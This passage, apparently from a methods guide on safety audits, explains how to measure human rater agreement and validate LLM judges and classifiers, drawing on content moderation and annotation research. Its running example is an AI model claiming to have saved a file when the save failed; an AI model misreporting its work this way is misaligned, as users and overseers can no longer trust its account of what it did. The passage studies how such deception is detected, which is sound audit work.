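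Klaus Krippendorff's advice for alpha is stricter. He recommends relying on data at 0.80 or above and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. Someone who borrows Landis and Koch's labels would therefore call an alpha of 0.7 "substantial", while Krippendorff would draw only tentative conclusions from the same data. For the intraclass correlation, *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* adopts a guideline by Koo and Li under which values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate, up to 0.9 good, and above that excellent. None of these thresholds accounts for the consequences of a wrong label in a particular audit.

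A small sample may not show which band applies. For the 200 transcripts, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.71, which spans "fair" to "substantial". If B had said "not deceptive" on just three of the 12 transcripts that both raters flagged, kappa would have been 0.40 instead of 0.52. With 50 transcripts in the same proportions, the interval would run from roughly 0.13 to 0.91, which is almost uninformative. The interval is narrower when labels are more evenly split. The three raters of medical responses had a kappa (in a version for several raters) of 0.64 on their 50 items, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.79.

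### Same raters, different criteria

Agreement can vary a great deal within one rubric. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to simulated users in distress, some of whom held delusional beliefs. Five annotators scored 180 conversation turns on three safety and four empathy criteria, and 158 of the turns had at least two annotators. An LLM judge applied the same rubrics. All figures in the table are Krippendorff's alpha.

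| Criterion | Between raters | Raters and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: confirms a delusion | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Safety: enables harm | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Safety: directs the user to support | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Empathy: validates emotions | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Empathy: gives unsolicited advice | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Empathy: encourages elaboration | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Empathy: dismisses emotions | 0.27 | 0.31 |

Carelessness doesn't easily explain this gap, because the same people scored both sets of criteria after the same training. Before starting, they had to open every page of the rubric, study a reference card on delusions and work through examples with explained answers. Aquilina and colleagues attribute the low figures to the subjectivity of empathy. The form of the questions probably contributes too. Raters can check the text to see whether a reply tells the user to seek support, but for the empathy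 criteria they have to rate how much of a quality it has, as "not at all", "somewhat" or "very". Some of the gap could also come from the distribution of scores, which can't be determined from alpha alone.

*PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found a similar split with two annotators. Their kappas were 0.85 on whether a reply refused and 0.89 on whether it pointed to outside resources, but only 0.20 on its psychological grounding and 0.29 on its relevance. An average would hide these differences, so an auditor who reports a classifier's results by criterion needs to report human agreement by criterion too. When agreement is as low as it was for grounding and relevance, the auditor has little basis for calling the classifier right or wrong.

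### What discussion and filtering remove

For TASTE, their benchmark of research proposals, Baig and colleagues combined discussion with filtering by confidence, and their data show what each step contributed. Four researchers independently rated each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, so partners simply persuading each other would not have raised the measured agreement.

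Across all confidence levels, discussion didn't improve agreement, which was 53% before and 49% after (guessing would give 50%). Agreement rose only among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%, which suggests that the conversation added something that pooling opinions did not. But fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion (65 of 353) were made with strong confidence.

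The final benchmark also required a gap of at least two points between the two proposals' scores. Estimated agreement on it is 77%, or 83% by Baig and colleagues' more conventional calculation, which covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. The filters had already removed most of the close calls, along with every label from four of the ten researchers. Two of the remaining six supplied 71% of the final labels. Someone who often feels sure has more influence on such a benchmark than someone who often doubts, regardless of whose judgment is better.

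Discarding items on which raters disagree is reasonable for a benchmark meant to test whether models can recognise clear differences in quality, but it could make a safety audit misleading. The discarded transcripts are likely to be the ambiguous ones, such as a false claim with no sign of what the model believed, and the classifier will still have to label such transcripts during the audit. Its accuracy on the filtered sample would then overstate its accuracy in the audit, and a deception rate calculated from that sample could be too high or too low. Auditors who filter should keep the discarded items and report how many there were, along with the classifier's separate results on them.

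### Finding the cause of low agreement

An auditor can't tell what to fix from a low agreement coefficient alone. Once the auditor has checked the counts and ruled out a shortage of positive cases as the sole cause, the best next step is to read the cases the raters disagreed on and ask each rater for reasons.

When a rubric is vague, raters who disagree can usually each defend their label by citing its wording. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, had three clinicians check replies against criteria such as "identifies that this could be a suicide attempt". Some replies acted on the danger without naming it. The guidelines didn't specify whether that was enough, and criteria of this type had the lowest agreement in the study (AC1 = 0.604). An auditor can test whether the rubric is at fault by adding the missing rule, giving the same raters fresh items,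 and checking whether agreement rises sharply.

Poorly trained or inattentive raters make less regular errors. They misread passages, forget rules, or change their minds when they see an item again. McHugh contrasts recording whether a patient survived, which hardly anyone gets wrong, with judging how red the skin around a wound is, which requires careful training and a check on raters' agreement. Mixing in a few items with agreed answers will show who needs more practice, and having raters repeat some of their own items after a week or two will show who is inconsistent. A rater who is stricter than the others will pass the repeat test but stand out in the overall rates, as the lenient rater of medical responses did.

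Raters sometimes disagree because they lack information and make different assumptions. One may assume that the assistant saw an error message before it claimed to have saved a file, while another assumes it didn't. The auditor can show both raters the tool log and check whether they then agree. More training on the rubric would not help, because the answer isn't in the text they were given.

The remaining disagreements are real disputes, in which the raters have understood the text and the rubric, have the same information, and can explain each other's position without accepting it. These can be a large share of the total. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by main cause. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone didn't know of relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems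 or techniques would behave, and 21% from different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. Clearer instructions might settle some of the disputes over weighting, but only by imposing one answer. They would do little to resolve the different expectations.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong. If an auditor shows ten people only the reply "I've saved the file", all ten may label it honest. They can't see whether the file exists, so its absence won't affect their kappa. Some scoring rules produce agreement by pushing everyone's errors in the same direction. *Agent-ValueBench* includes an instruction to give the lower defensible score when in doubt. This probably makes raters more consistent, but if the higher score is often correct, their scores will be consistently too low.

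Raters with similar backgrounds may also share assumptions that outsiders would question. The TASTE researchers all came from one AI safety research centre and one fellowship programme, and Baig and colleagues caution that other safety researchers may have different preferences. Hiring more raters from the same places would make the estimate of agreement more precise but wouldn't expose shared assumptions. Raters from elsewhere might, and so might evidence that doesn't depend on interpreting the transcript, such as a check of whether the file exists.

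## Handling lasting disagreement: methods from content moderation

Raters sometimes still disagree when they have a clear rubric, good training and full information, and the auditor has to decide how to count the disputed cases. Social media companies face this problem daily, because they must either keep a post up or take it down however much people disagree about it. They have developed ways to get thousands of moderators to apply one policy consistently. Researchers who study toxic comments have instead worked on what to do about the people who would have decided differently.

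### How platforms keep moderators consistent

Consistency starts with a written policy, which can be very long. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Facebook moderation guidelines a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

In a calibration session, moderators label the same posts separately and compare their answers, and then the policy's owner tells them which answer is correct. A platform's policy team can overrule everyone and add its decision to the guidelines for moderators who weren't at the session. The researchers who discussed proposals for the TASTE benchmark, by contrast, could only try to persuade each other.

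Platforms also check their moderators by mixing posts with agreed labels into the ordinary queue, and an auditor can check raters the same way. Several wrong answers may mean that the moderator is making mistakes, or that the agreed labels are out of date because the policy has changed. An auditor can also rerun the LLM classifier on these items whenever the prompt or model changes.

Double review sends a post to a second moderator who can't see the first one's decision. Even experienced moderators often differ. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of a popular Reddit forum whose moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts. Kappa was 0.46 for comments that two moderators had labelled. A senior reviewer can break such ties, but an auditor using this method should keep the two original labels, because the final label doesn't show that the moderators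 disagreed.

Appeals reveal wrongful removals because people whose posts are removed have a reason to complain. They reveal much less about harmful posts that the system never flagged. To find those, a platform has to review a random sample of unflagged content, and the sample must be large if violations are rare.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which the European Union adopted in 2022, requires all but small online services to publish reports on their content moderation at least once a year. A service that moderates automatically must describe what the automation is for, give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate, and list the safeguards around it. It must also report how many complaints it received about its decisions and how many decisions it reversed. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a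 year and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. An auditor of a multilingual AI model could also report classifier accuracy by language, because a classifier that works well in English may do badly in Maltese, and an overall average would not show this.

The Act doesn't prescribe a formula for the error rate, and plausible formulas give very different answers. Suppose a platform's software removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 4,000 of the removals, and staff restore 1,000 posts. The platform could divide the restored posts by all removals and report an error rate of 1%, or divide them by the appeals and report 25%. The 1% is probably too low, because many people never appeal. The 25% is probably too high for all removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case. If moderators rechecked a random sample of 1,000 removals and judged 60 of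 them to be mistakes, the estimate would be 6%.

All three figures cover only posts the software removed, so they bear on its precision. The platform would need the random sample of unflagged posts to estimate recall. Readers of a safety audit likewise need to know which items an "error rate" covers and who decided which of them were errors.

### One prescribed reading or the raters' own views

Röttger and colleagues argue that anyone collecting labels should decide in advance how to handle subjectivity. In prescriptive labelling, raters set aside their own opinions and apply the one view set out in the guidelines. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own opinions, and the labels work like survey answers.

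Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of three sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa (several raters) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? With detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

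Raters given the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them. The short definition apparently left raters to fall back on their own opinions. Auditors whose rubric is a sentence or two long may therefore be collecting raters' opinions when they believe they are applying a standard.

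Disagreement also means different things under the two approaches. Under a prescriptive rubric, it means that a rater made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, and either should be fixed. Under a descriptive rubric, disagreement may be what the researcher wanted to find. A low kappa then shows that the question is subjective, but it can't show whether the raters did good work.

The choice between prescriptive and descriptive labels determines which claims an audit can support. Prescriptive labels can show, for example, that the model broke a published rule in 3% of conversations, but not that users would object to those conversations. Descriptive labels can show that a third of adult users would find a reply harmful, but only if the raters represent adult users. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of opinion takes dozens of raters per item, if not hundreds.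 A majority vote among three contractors on whether a reply is "harmful" supports neither kind of claim, because the contractors have no published rule to apply and are too few to represent users.

Outsiders can dispute prescriptive guidelines, as they can any published definition. But the kappa of 0.78 shows only that 20 people could follow the guidelines. Somebody still has to choose which view the guidelines encode, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people are not involved.

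### What toxicity research found

In the early 2020s, several research groups studied what happens to minority views when a dataset records only the majority's label. They worked mainly on toxic comments and used classifiers that are primitive by today's standards, but their results are at least as much about the human labels as about the classifiers.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues wanted to count each rater's stable view while ignoring slips. They defined a rater's "primary label" as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times without remembering earlier answers. To estimate how often people depart from it, they used cases in which a rater had unknowingly or routinely received the same item twice. If *p* is the chance of a departure, two answers to a yes-or-no question differ when exactly one of them is a departure, so the rate of self-disagreement is

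*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For one group of contested comments, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which gives a *p* of about 0.18. The method then removes the estimated slips from the mix of labels. If six of ten raters called such a comment toxic, it estimates that about 65% of raters hold that as their stable view. It then scores the classifier against many individual stable views instead of one majority label.

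The largest dataset they used came from Jigsaw, a Google unit, and had 1.8 million comments, most of them rated by four to ten people. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A typical model scored 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against raters' individual views, and its recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499. A hypothetical classifier that always predicted the majority label would have scored 0.734 against individual views, so a better model could have gained very little.

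The size of the drop depends on how one estimates the slips. A different estimator, which needs no repeated labels, gave a limit of 0.806. The contrast with less contested tasks is still large. For picking the intended meaning of an ambiguous word, always predicting the majority label gave 99.7% accuracy even after the adjustment. An auditor can run this check on a small pilot sample, before building any classifier, to learn how many people would disagree with even the best single label.

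A follow-up, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), lets the classifier's operator choose whose views count. The operator sets the makeup of a "jury" by characteristics such as gender, race or political affiliation. The system draws matching raters from the dataset and predicts how each would label a new comment. It averages the jury's predicted scores, repeats the process with fresh draws, and reports the median of the averages. Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries for a toxicity task. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's implicit jury, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

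That 14% shows that the choice of raters affects results, but not that the new results were better. The jurors' votes were also predictions, which missed each person's actual rating by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained only on the combined labels.

Other studies asked how raters' characteristics relate to their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57), and people who thought hate speech does serious harm were more likely to (0.53). Race made a smaller difference. On average, Black raters scored these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters scored them 3.59. In a second study, 173 people rated 571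 posts, with six raters per post, and both beliefs were again linked to the ratings.

These are correlations from only 15 hand-picked posts, but they suggest that balancing a panel by race or gender alone won't balance it by attitude. Sap and colleagues also found that, on anti-Black posts, scores from PerspectiveAPI, a widely used toxicity classifier, were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs than to those of other raters.

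Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, brought this approach to chatbot safety. They recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers across age and ethnic groups, and had each person rate the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. This left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most labelling projects. A second set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India.

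Aroyo and colleagues had enough ratings to compare agreement within groups. Latine raters had the highest agreement on a chance-corrected coefficient, but white raters had the highest when agreement was measured as the share who chose the most popular answer. Each group had only about 20 to 25 members, so neither result is much evidence about Latine or white Americans in general.

*SimBench* (2025) includes the larger DICES set in a test of whether language models can simulate the answers of human groups. If they could do so reliably, an auditor might estimate how a large group of people would label a transcript without recruiting them, but would still need to check the estimate against labels from real people.

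### When one rater would accept two labels

Looking for each rater's stable view assumes that the rater has one. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that a person who wavers might accept either answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) address this possibility in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They call an item indeterminate if a rater could reasonably give it more than one label because the item lacks context or the rubric is vague.

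Most studies use forced choice, in which the rater must pick one label. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a "response set" of every label the rater considers reasonable. The choice of method can reverse the ranking of two judges. In a hypothetical set of 100 transcripts, the raters consider "deceptive" the only reasonable label for 20, "not deceptive" the only reasonable label for 60, and either label reasonable for the remaining 20. When forced to choose, they label those last 20 "not deceptive".

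Judge A agrees with the raters about which labels are reasonable for every transcript, but when forced to choose one label, it outputs "deceptive" for the 20 unclear transcripts. Judge B marks "not deceptive" as the only reasonable label for all 20 and matches the raters on the rest.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters under forced choice | 80% | 100% |
| Agreement on whether "deceptive" is a reasonable label | 100% | 80% |

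Suppose an auditor wants people to review every transcript that could reasonably count as deceptive, and there are 40 of them. Judge A finds all 40 and judge B finds 20, but a standard validation would select judge B.

More forced-choice labels wouldn't solve the problem, because they don't record whether a rater would also accept another label. If 20% of raters choose "deceptive" for a transcript, the other 80% might all reject that label, or half of them might find it acceptable too. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, forced-choice labels reveal all the labels each rater finds acceptable only if the instructions say how to resolve unclear cases. One way is to add a "maybe" option for items where both answers are reasonable.

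They then tested how much this could matter in practice, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed as much as 31% worse than those selected by response sets. In a toxicity task from an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight LLMs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. By response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

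These figures show how bad the problem can get, not how often it occurs. Guerdan and colleagues had the LLMs answer in both formats, but the human labels came from existing forced-choice datasets, so they had to model the human response sets. They varied the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. When this probability was low, some forced-choice methods that compared the full distribution of human labels with the judge's distribution worked almost as well. The gap widened once the probability reached about 20 to 30%. They could measure this probability for the LLMs, and the estimates for one task (the fluency of summaries) ranged from 10% to 53%, so judges seem to resolve unclear cases in very different ways.

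Guerdan and colleagues advise auditors to write instructions that resolve unclear cases wherever possible and, where it isn't, to collect response sets, in which raters mark every reasonable label. An auditor who already has forced-choice labels can have raters label only a small subset in both formats. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with full response sets. Response sets take raters more effort, and the auditor still has to decide how to count an item marked both deceptive and not deceptive. A team screening for cases to investigate would probably count it as deceptive, while a team reporting only clear deception would leave it out.

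### Four agreement figures from the same labels

Researchers have a lot of latitude in how they report human agreement, as one study of values shows. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognise which value a short Russian text expresses. They used ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, tradition, conformity and self-direction. For example, a text saying that people should study and gain knowledge independently expresses self-direction.

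Two language models supplied the reference labels. One labelled a pool of about 70,000 texts, the other labelled some 43,000 of these, and they agreed on 14,516. For each of ten values, Chetvergov and colleagues kept 100 of the highest-scoring texts on which the models agreed. Twelve people then labelled these 1,000 texts, with two people working independently on each. They used a guide to the ten values and had to choose one main value per text.

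The published percentages make it possible to work out what happened to every text.

| The two raters' choices | Texts |
|---|---|
| Both chose the reference label | 611 |
| One chose the reference label, the other didn't | 339 |
| Both chose the same other label | 13 |
| They chose two different other labels | 37 |

A report could truthfully describe this outcome in any of four ways:

| Possible sentence in a report | What it counts |
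|---|---|
| "Human raters supported 95.0% of the labels." | Texts where at least one rater chose the reference label (611 + 339) |
| "Raters matched the reference label 78.1% of the time (kappa 0.76)." | Individual judgments, 1,561 of 2,000 |
| "Raters agreed with each other on 62.4% of texts (kappa 0.58)." | Texts where both chose the same label (611 + 13) |
| "Both raters confirmed 61.1% of the labels." | Texts where both chose the reference label |

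The 95.0% is the highest figure but the least informative. A text counts as supported even if one of its two raters rejected the label, and adding raters can only raise the figure. Two people guessing at random among ten values would support 19% of the labels, and ten people would support 65%. The figure does show that few labels were rejected by both raters. An auditor who wants to know whether people read the texts alike should look at the 62.4% and its kappa. The 78.1% measures how well the reference label approximates one person's judgment.

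Chetvergov and colleagues publish all these numbers and suggest that some disagreements reflect texts with a plausible second reading. That may be right, but raters couldn't record a second value, so the data don't show which disagreements come from such texts and which are mistakes. Collecting response sets could have shown this. The pattern of disagreement also gives little sign of a distinct group of ambiguous texts. If each rater had independently disagreed with the reference label on 22% of texts, both would have matched it on about 609, close to the 611 observed. Keeping only those 611 texts may therefore do little to select the clearer ones.

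All four figures would probably be lower on ordinary material, because the study used texts on which two models had already agreed. Gemma-4-26B, the best language model in the study, matched the reference labels on 85.9% of texts, more often than the human raters did. This does not establish that it classifies better than people, because other language models chose those labels and Gemma may simply share some of their tendencies.

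### Who gets to settle the meaning

A platform writes its own policy, so it can settle disagreements about that policy by clarifying what it meant. If its rules state that a certain insult counts as harassment, a moderator who disagrees is mistaken about the policy. The platform cannot settle disagreements about what is illegal in the same way, because legislators and courts define illegal content.

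An AI laboratory has the same authority over a rule such as "our model must not claim to have saved a file when the save failed", but not over words like "deceptive" or "harmful", which readers of its audit will understand in their own way. A laboratory that audits itself also sets the standard its own product must meet, whereas a platform's policy mainly applies to its users.

That conflict of interest could affect the results of every method in this section. In the example with two judges, the laboratory could report a deception rate of 20% or 40% from the same human opinions, depending on how it resolved the unclear transcripts. Detailed guidelines that resolved them all in the model's favour would also raise agreement between raters, so the lower rate would come with a higher kappa. The laboratory could also choose a sympathetic jury, or quote the most favourable of four agreement figures.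 None of this requires bad faith, since people who work on a model may sincerely find its excuses convincing.

Appeals correct some of a platform's mistakes, but safety audits have no close equivalent. The author of a removed post knows about the removal and can contest it, whereas a user whom a model misled rarely learns that an auditor labelled the conversation "honest". Outside reviewers could contest such labels if they had access to a random sample of transcripts, including unflagged ones, and could publish their own labels. A laboratory can also set its rule for unclear cases before it sees any results, and report the rate under both the strict and the lenient reading. Readers can then compare the two rates to see how much the finding depends on which reading the laboratory chose when assessing itself.

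## Comparing the classifier with human labels

Once an auditor has human labels and a rule for disputed cases, comparing the classifier's labels with the human labels mostly involves counting agreements and disagreements. Interpreting the counts is harder because human labels contain mistakes too.

The classifier in the invented audit of 10,000 conversations has an accuracy of 94.9%, but its kappa is only 0.40 because deception is rare there. Kappa doesn't distinguish missed deception from false alarms. Suppose a more cautious classifier flagged only 70 conversations, 55 of them correctly. Its kappa would also be 0.40, but it would miss 145 of the 200 deceptive conversations, while the original classifier misses 20. Auditors therefore need to report recall and specificity, or all four counts, alongside kappa.

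### What agreement with each kind of reference shows

Agreement with one rater can be higher or lower than the classifier's true accuracy. Suppose the classifier and the rater are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of items and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%, which understates the classifier's accuracy. If they make the same errors, they agree on every item even though the classifier is wrong on 10%. Shared errors are quite likely if the auditor wrote the classifier's prompt while studying that rater's labels, or if both were given the reply "I've saved the file" without the tool log that would show whether the file was saved.

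A rater's mistakes distort a classifier's measured recall more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a rater labels all 10,000 conversations, misses 20 of the 200 deceptive ones and wrongly flags 98 of the 9,800 honest ones. This rater is right 98.8% of the time. But a flawless classifier checked against these labels would appear to have a recall of only 65%, because the 98 honest conversations that the rater wrongly flagged would count as misses. An auditor who sees a low recall like this should reread the disagreements before changing the classifier.

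A majority vote removes many mistakes by individual raters. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right on 97.2% of items. A vote helps much less if the raters share a misunderstanding, and it can hide a real dispute. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the author (a physician) and two independent clinicians judged 50 medical responses. The author and one clinician agreed on 47 of them, so the majority label was nearly always theirs, and the other, more lenient clinician had almost no influence on it.

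An adjudicated label comes from discussion or a senior person's ruling. It is the best of these references when the adjudicators know the subject and have evidence that the first raters lacked, such as a log showing whether the file exists. Adjudication by the original raters adds less. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots reply to users with symptoms of psychosis. Two raters labelled the replies independently (kappa 0.80) and then settled their disagreements together. Clinicians had helped write the criteria and advised the raters, but neither rater had clinical training, so matching their consensus shows only that a judge agrees with two well-briefed laypeople.

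The reference can also be another language model. High agreement then shows that the classifier can replace that model, which is useful if the classifier is cheaper. However, agreement is weak evidence that the classifier is correct, because models can share mistakes. In the medical study, four model judges from different companies all approved the same 31 responses, but the stricter clinician approved only 74% of them.

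### The human-agreement ceiling

A common argument is that a judge is good enough if it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, because no judge can agree with everyone when people contradict each other.

Comparing a judge's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other is reasonable if both figures measure the same thing, but researchers often compare the judge with the raters' consensus and the raters with each other in pairs. Suppose three raters and a judge are all 90% accurate, with independent errors. Any two of the raters agree on 82% of items. The judge agrees with the majority on 88%, because the majority label contains fewer mistakes than any one person's labels. The judge therefore seems to outperform the raters, although it is only as accurate as each of them. A judge that is only 84% accurate would still agree with the majority on 82%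 of items and seem to match the raters.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) make this unequal comparison in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They used GPT-5 to score what people had produced with a chatbot's help, and had three people score 54 submissions for each of three tasks. Overall, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.301 with the average of the three raters' scores, while pairs of raters had a mean correlation of 0.298. Morabito and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and call human agreement the "practical ceiling" for an LLM judge.

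A fairer benchmark is how well a fourth person, as good as the other three, would match their average. If *r* is the correlation between two raters, the expected value is roughly

*r* / √((1 + 2*r*) / 3)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures.

| Task | Two people | Judge and the average of three people | Fourth person and the same average (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
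| Recreating a target image | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Writing to an employer | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 |
| Inventing funny acronyms | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 |
| Overall | 0.298 | 0.301 | 0.41 |

The judge probably did at least as well as another person on images, but much worse on the two writing tasks. On images, its agreement with the human average (0.575) was well above the agreement between pairs of people (0.387), so pairwise agreement is not an upper limit on agreement with an average.

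*Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or posing as human. Six people, working in three pairs, labelled 90 replies, with both members of each pair labelling the same 30. On these replies, the benchmark's judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with individual raters 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), nearly as often as the raters agreed with their partners (88.9%, kappa 0.76).

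Even a fair comparison can show only that the judge is about as good as one more rater from the same pool, which is a low standard if those raters barely agree. The judge's errors may also do more damage than a person's. When an auditor uses both a strict rater and a lenient one, their biases partly cancel out, but a single judge that is too lenient will be lenient on every transcript.

### The alternative annotator test

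*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the fair comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. The auditor leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the LLM judge or that rater better matches the remaining raters. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose raters A and B label a transcript "deceptive", C labels it "not deceptive", and the judge says "deceptive". With C left out, the judge matches both remaining raters and C matches neither, so the item counts as a success for the judge only. With A left out, the judge and A each match one of the two remaining raters, and this tie counts as a success for both.

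After doing this for every item, the auditor has two percentages for each rater: how often the judge did at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the rater if a significance test shows that the judge's percentage is higher than the rater's, or lower by no more than a set margin. The auditor then corrects for running several tests, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

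The margin exists because a judge's labels are cheaper than a person's. Calderon and colleagues set it at 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. Those values may make sense when the goal is to save money, but a safety auditor often hires experts because the harm is serious, and may then want a smaller margin. Readers learn little from a report that a judge "passed" unless it also states the margin.

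Passing also depends on what the judge labels. Calderon and colleagues tested six models, now old, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting, but results varied within datasets. One dataset contained human ratings, on ten aspects, of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. Every model passed on sensitivity, and every model failed on four other aspects.

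Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when the labels are categories, a judge that always predicts the majority label gets the best possible score. The standard test is therefore unsuitable for an auditor who wants to preserve minority views, but the researchers suggest a modified version for that purpose.

The original test needs the same raters to label every item, which rarely happens in large labelling projects. A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label and checks how much the panel's agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If Krippendorff's alpha is 0.70 among people, it may fall no lower than 0.67 with the judge on the panel.

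Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model could handle every dataset. Judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each judge could use its best prompt. Some of that increase may be luck, since each judge had up to five attempts. On a dataset of hate speech, no judge passed.

Omar and colleagues could check the test itself on one dataset, of small photographs, because it had correct answers that were independent of the raters. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works for recognising objects, where people were 94% accurate. It is weaker evidence that the test works for deception, where all the raters may share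 a mistake.

The test is unreliable when human labellers hardly agree. If their alpha is 0.05, the permitted loss is 0.095, which is larger than the alpha itself. In simulations, a judge that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, which is still far below the levels usually recommended for drawing conclusions from labels.

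### Blind labels and approved labels

All these comparisons assume that people labelled the items without seeing the classifier's answers. Showing people each answer and asking whether they approve is quicker, but it measures how often they find the answer acceptable, and a person may accept a label they wouldn't have chosen.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) raises the question of how a model's measured performance changes when people label with its suggestions in view and their labels then become the reference. The model is then partly being compared with itself. Suppose a classifier and a rater would agree on 82% of items if the rater worked blind. If the rater sees the classifier's answers and adopts them for half of the items they would have labelled differently, agreement rises to 91%, although the classifier hasn't improved.

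Evidence is mixed on how readily human raters defer to a model's suggested labels. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), two annotators questioned an LLM's suggestions at first but grew more comfortable with them over time, though they still complained that some labels were too broad and that the model reacted too much to particular words. Their growing comfort could mean that they were deferring to the model, or that they had learned its suggestions were mostly good. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports that students who labelled posts with a model's suggestions in view corrected many of them and seemed less susceptible to the model's errors than one might fear. Neither study gives auditors a reliable way to correct for deference, which probably varies with the difficulty of the label and the raters' confidence in the model.

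What people are told about a chatbot can also sway their judgment of it. In the main experiment by Morabito and colleagues, 162 people used chatbots that a web page had described accurately, oversold or undersold. Before using the chatbot, people in the oversold group rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 in the undersold group. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close, even though the description had no effect on the quality of the work. The experiment measured general impressions of a chatbot, not labels on transcripts, but it is a good reason to hide from raters which model wrote a reply.

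If reviewers only approve or reject the items a classifier flagged, their checks can't show what it missed. An auditor who wants reviewers to see the classifier's explanation can have them label each item before seeing its answer, then show them the answer and explanation and record any change. The blind labels serve as the reference, and the changes show how often the explanation helped reviewers notice something they had overlooked or led them to abandon a correct label.

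### Results by criterion

Judges' agreement with people also varies by criterion. Reese and colleagues collected 64 replies from four chatbots and had three LLM judges answer seven yes-or-no questions about each. Overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Kappa for a single judge on a single criterion ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

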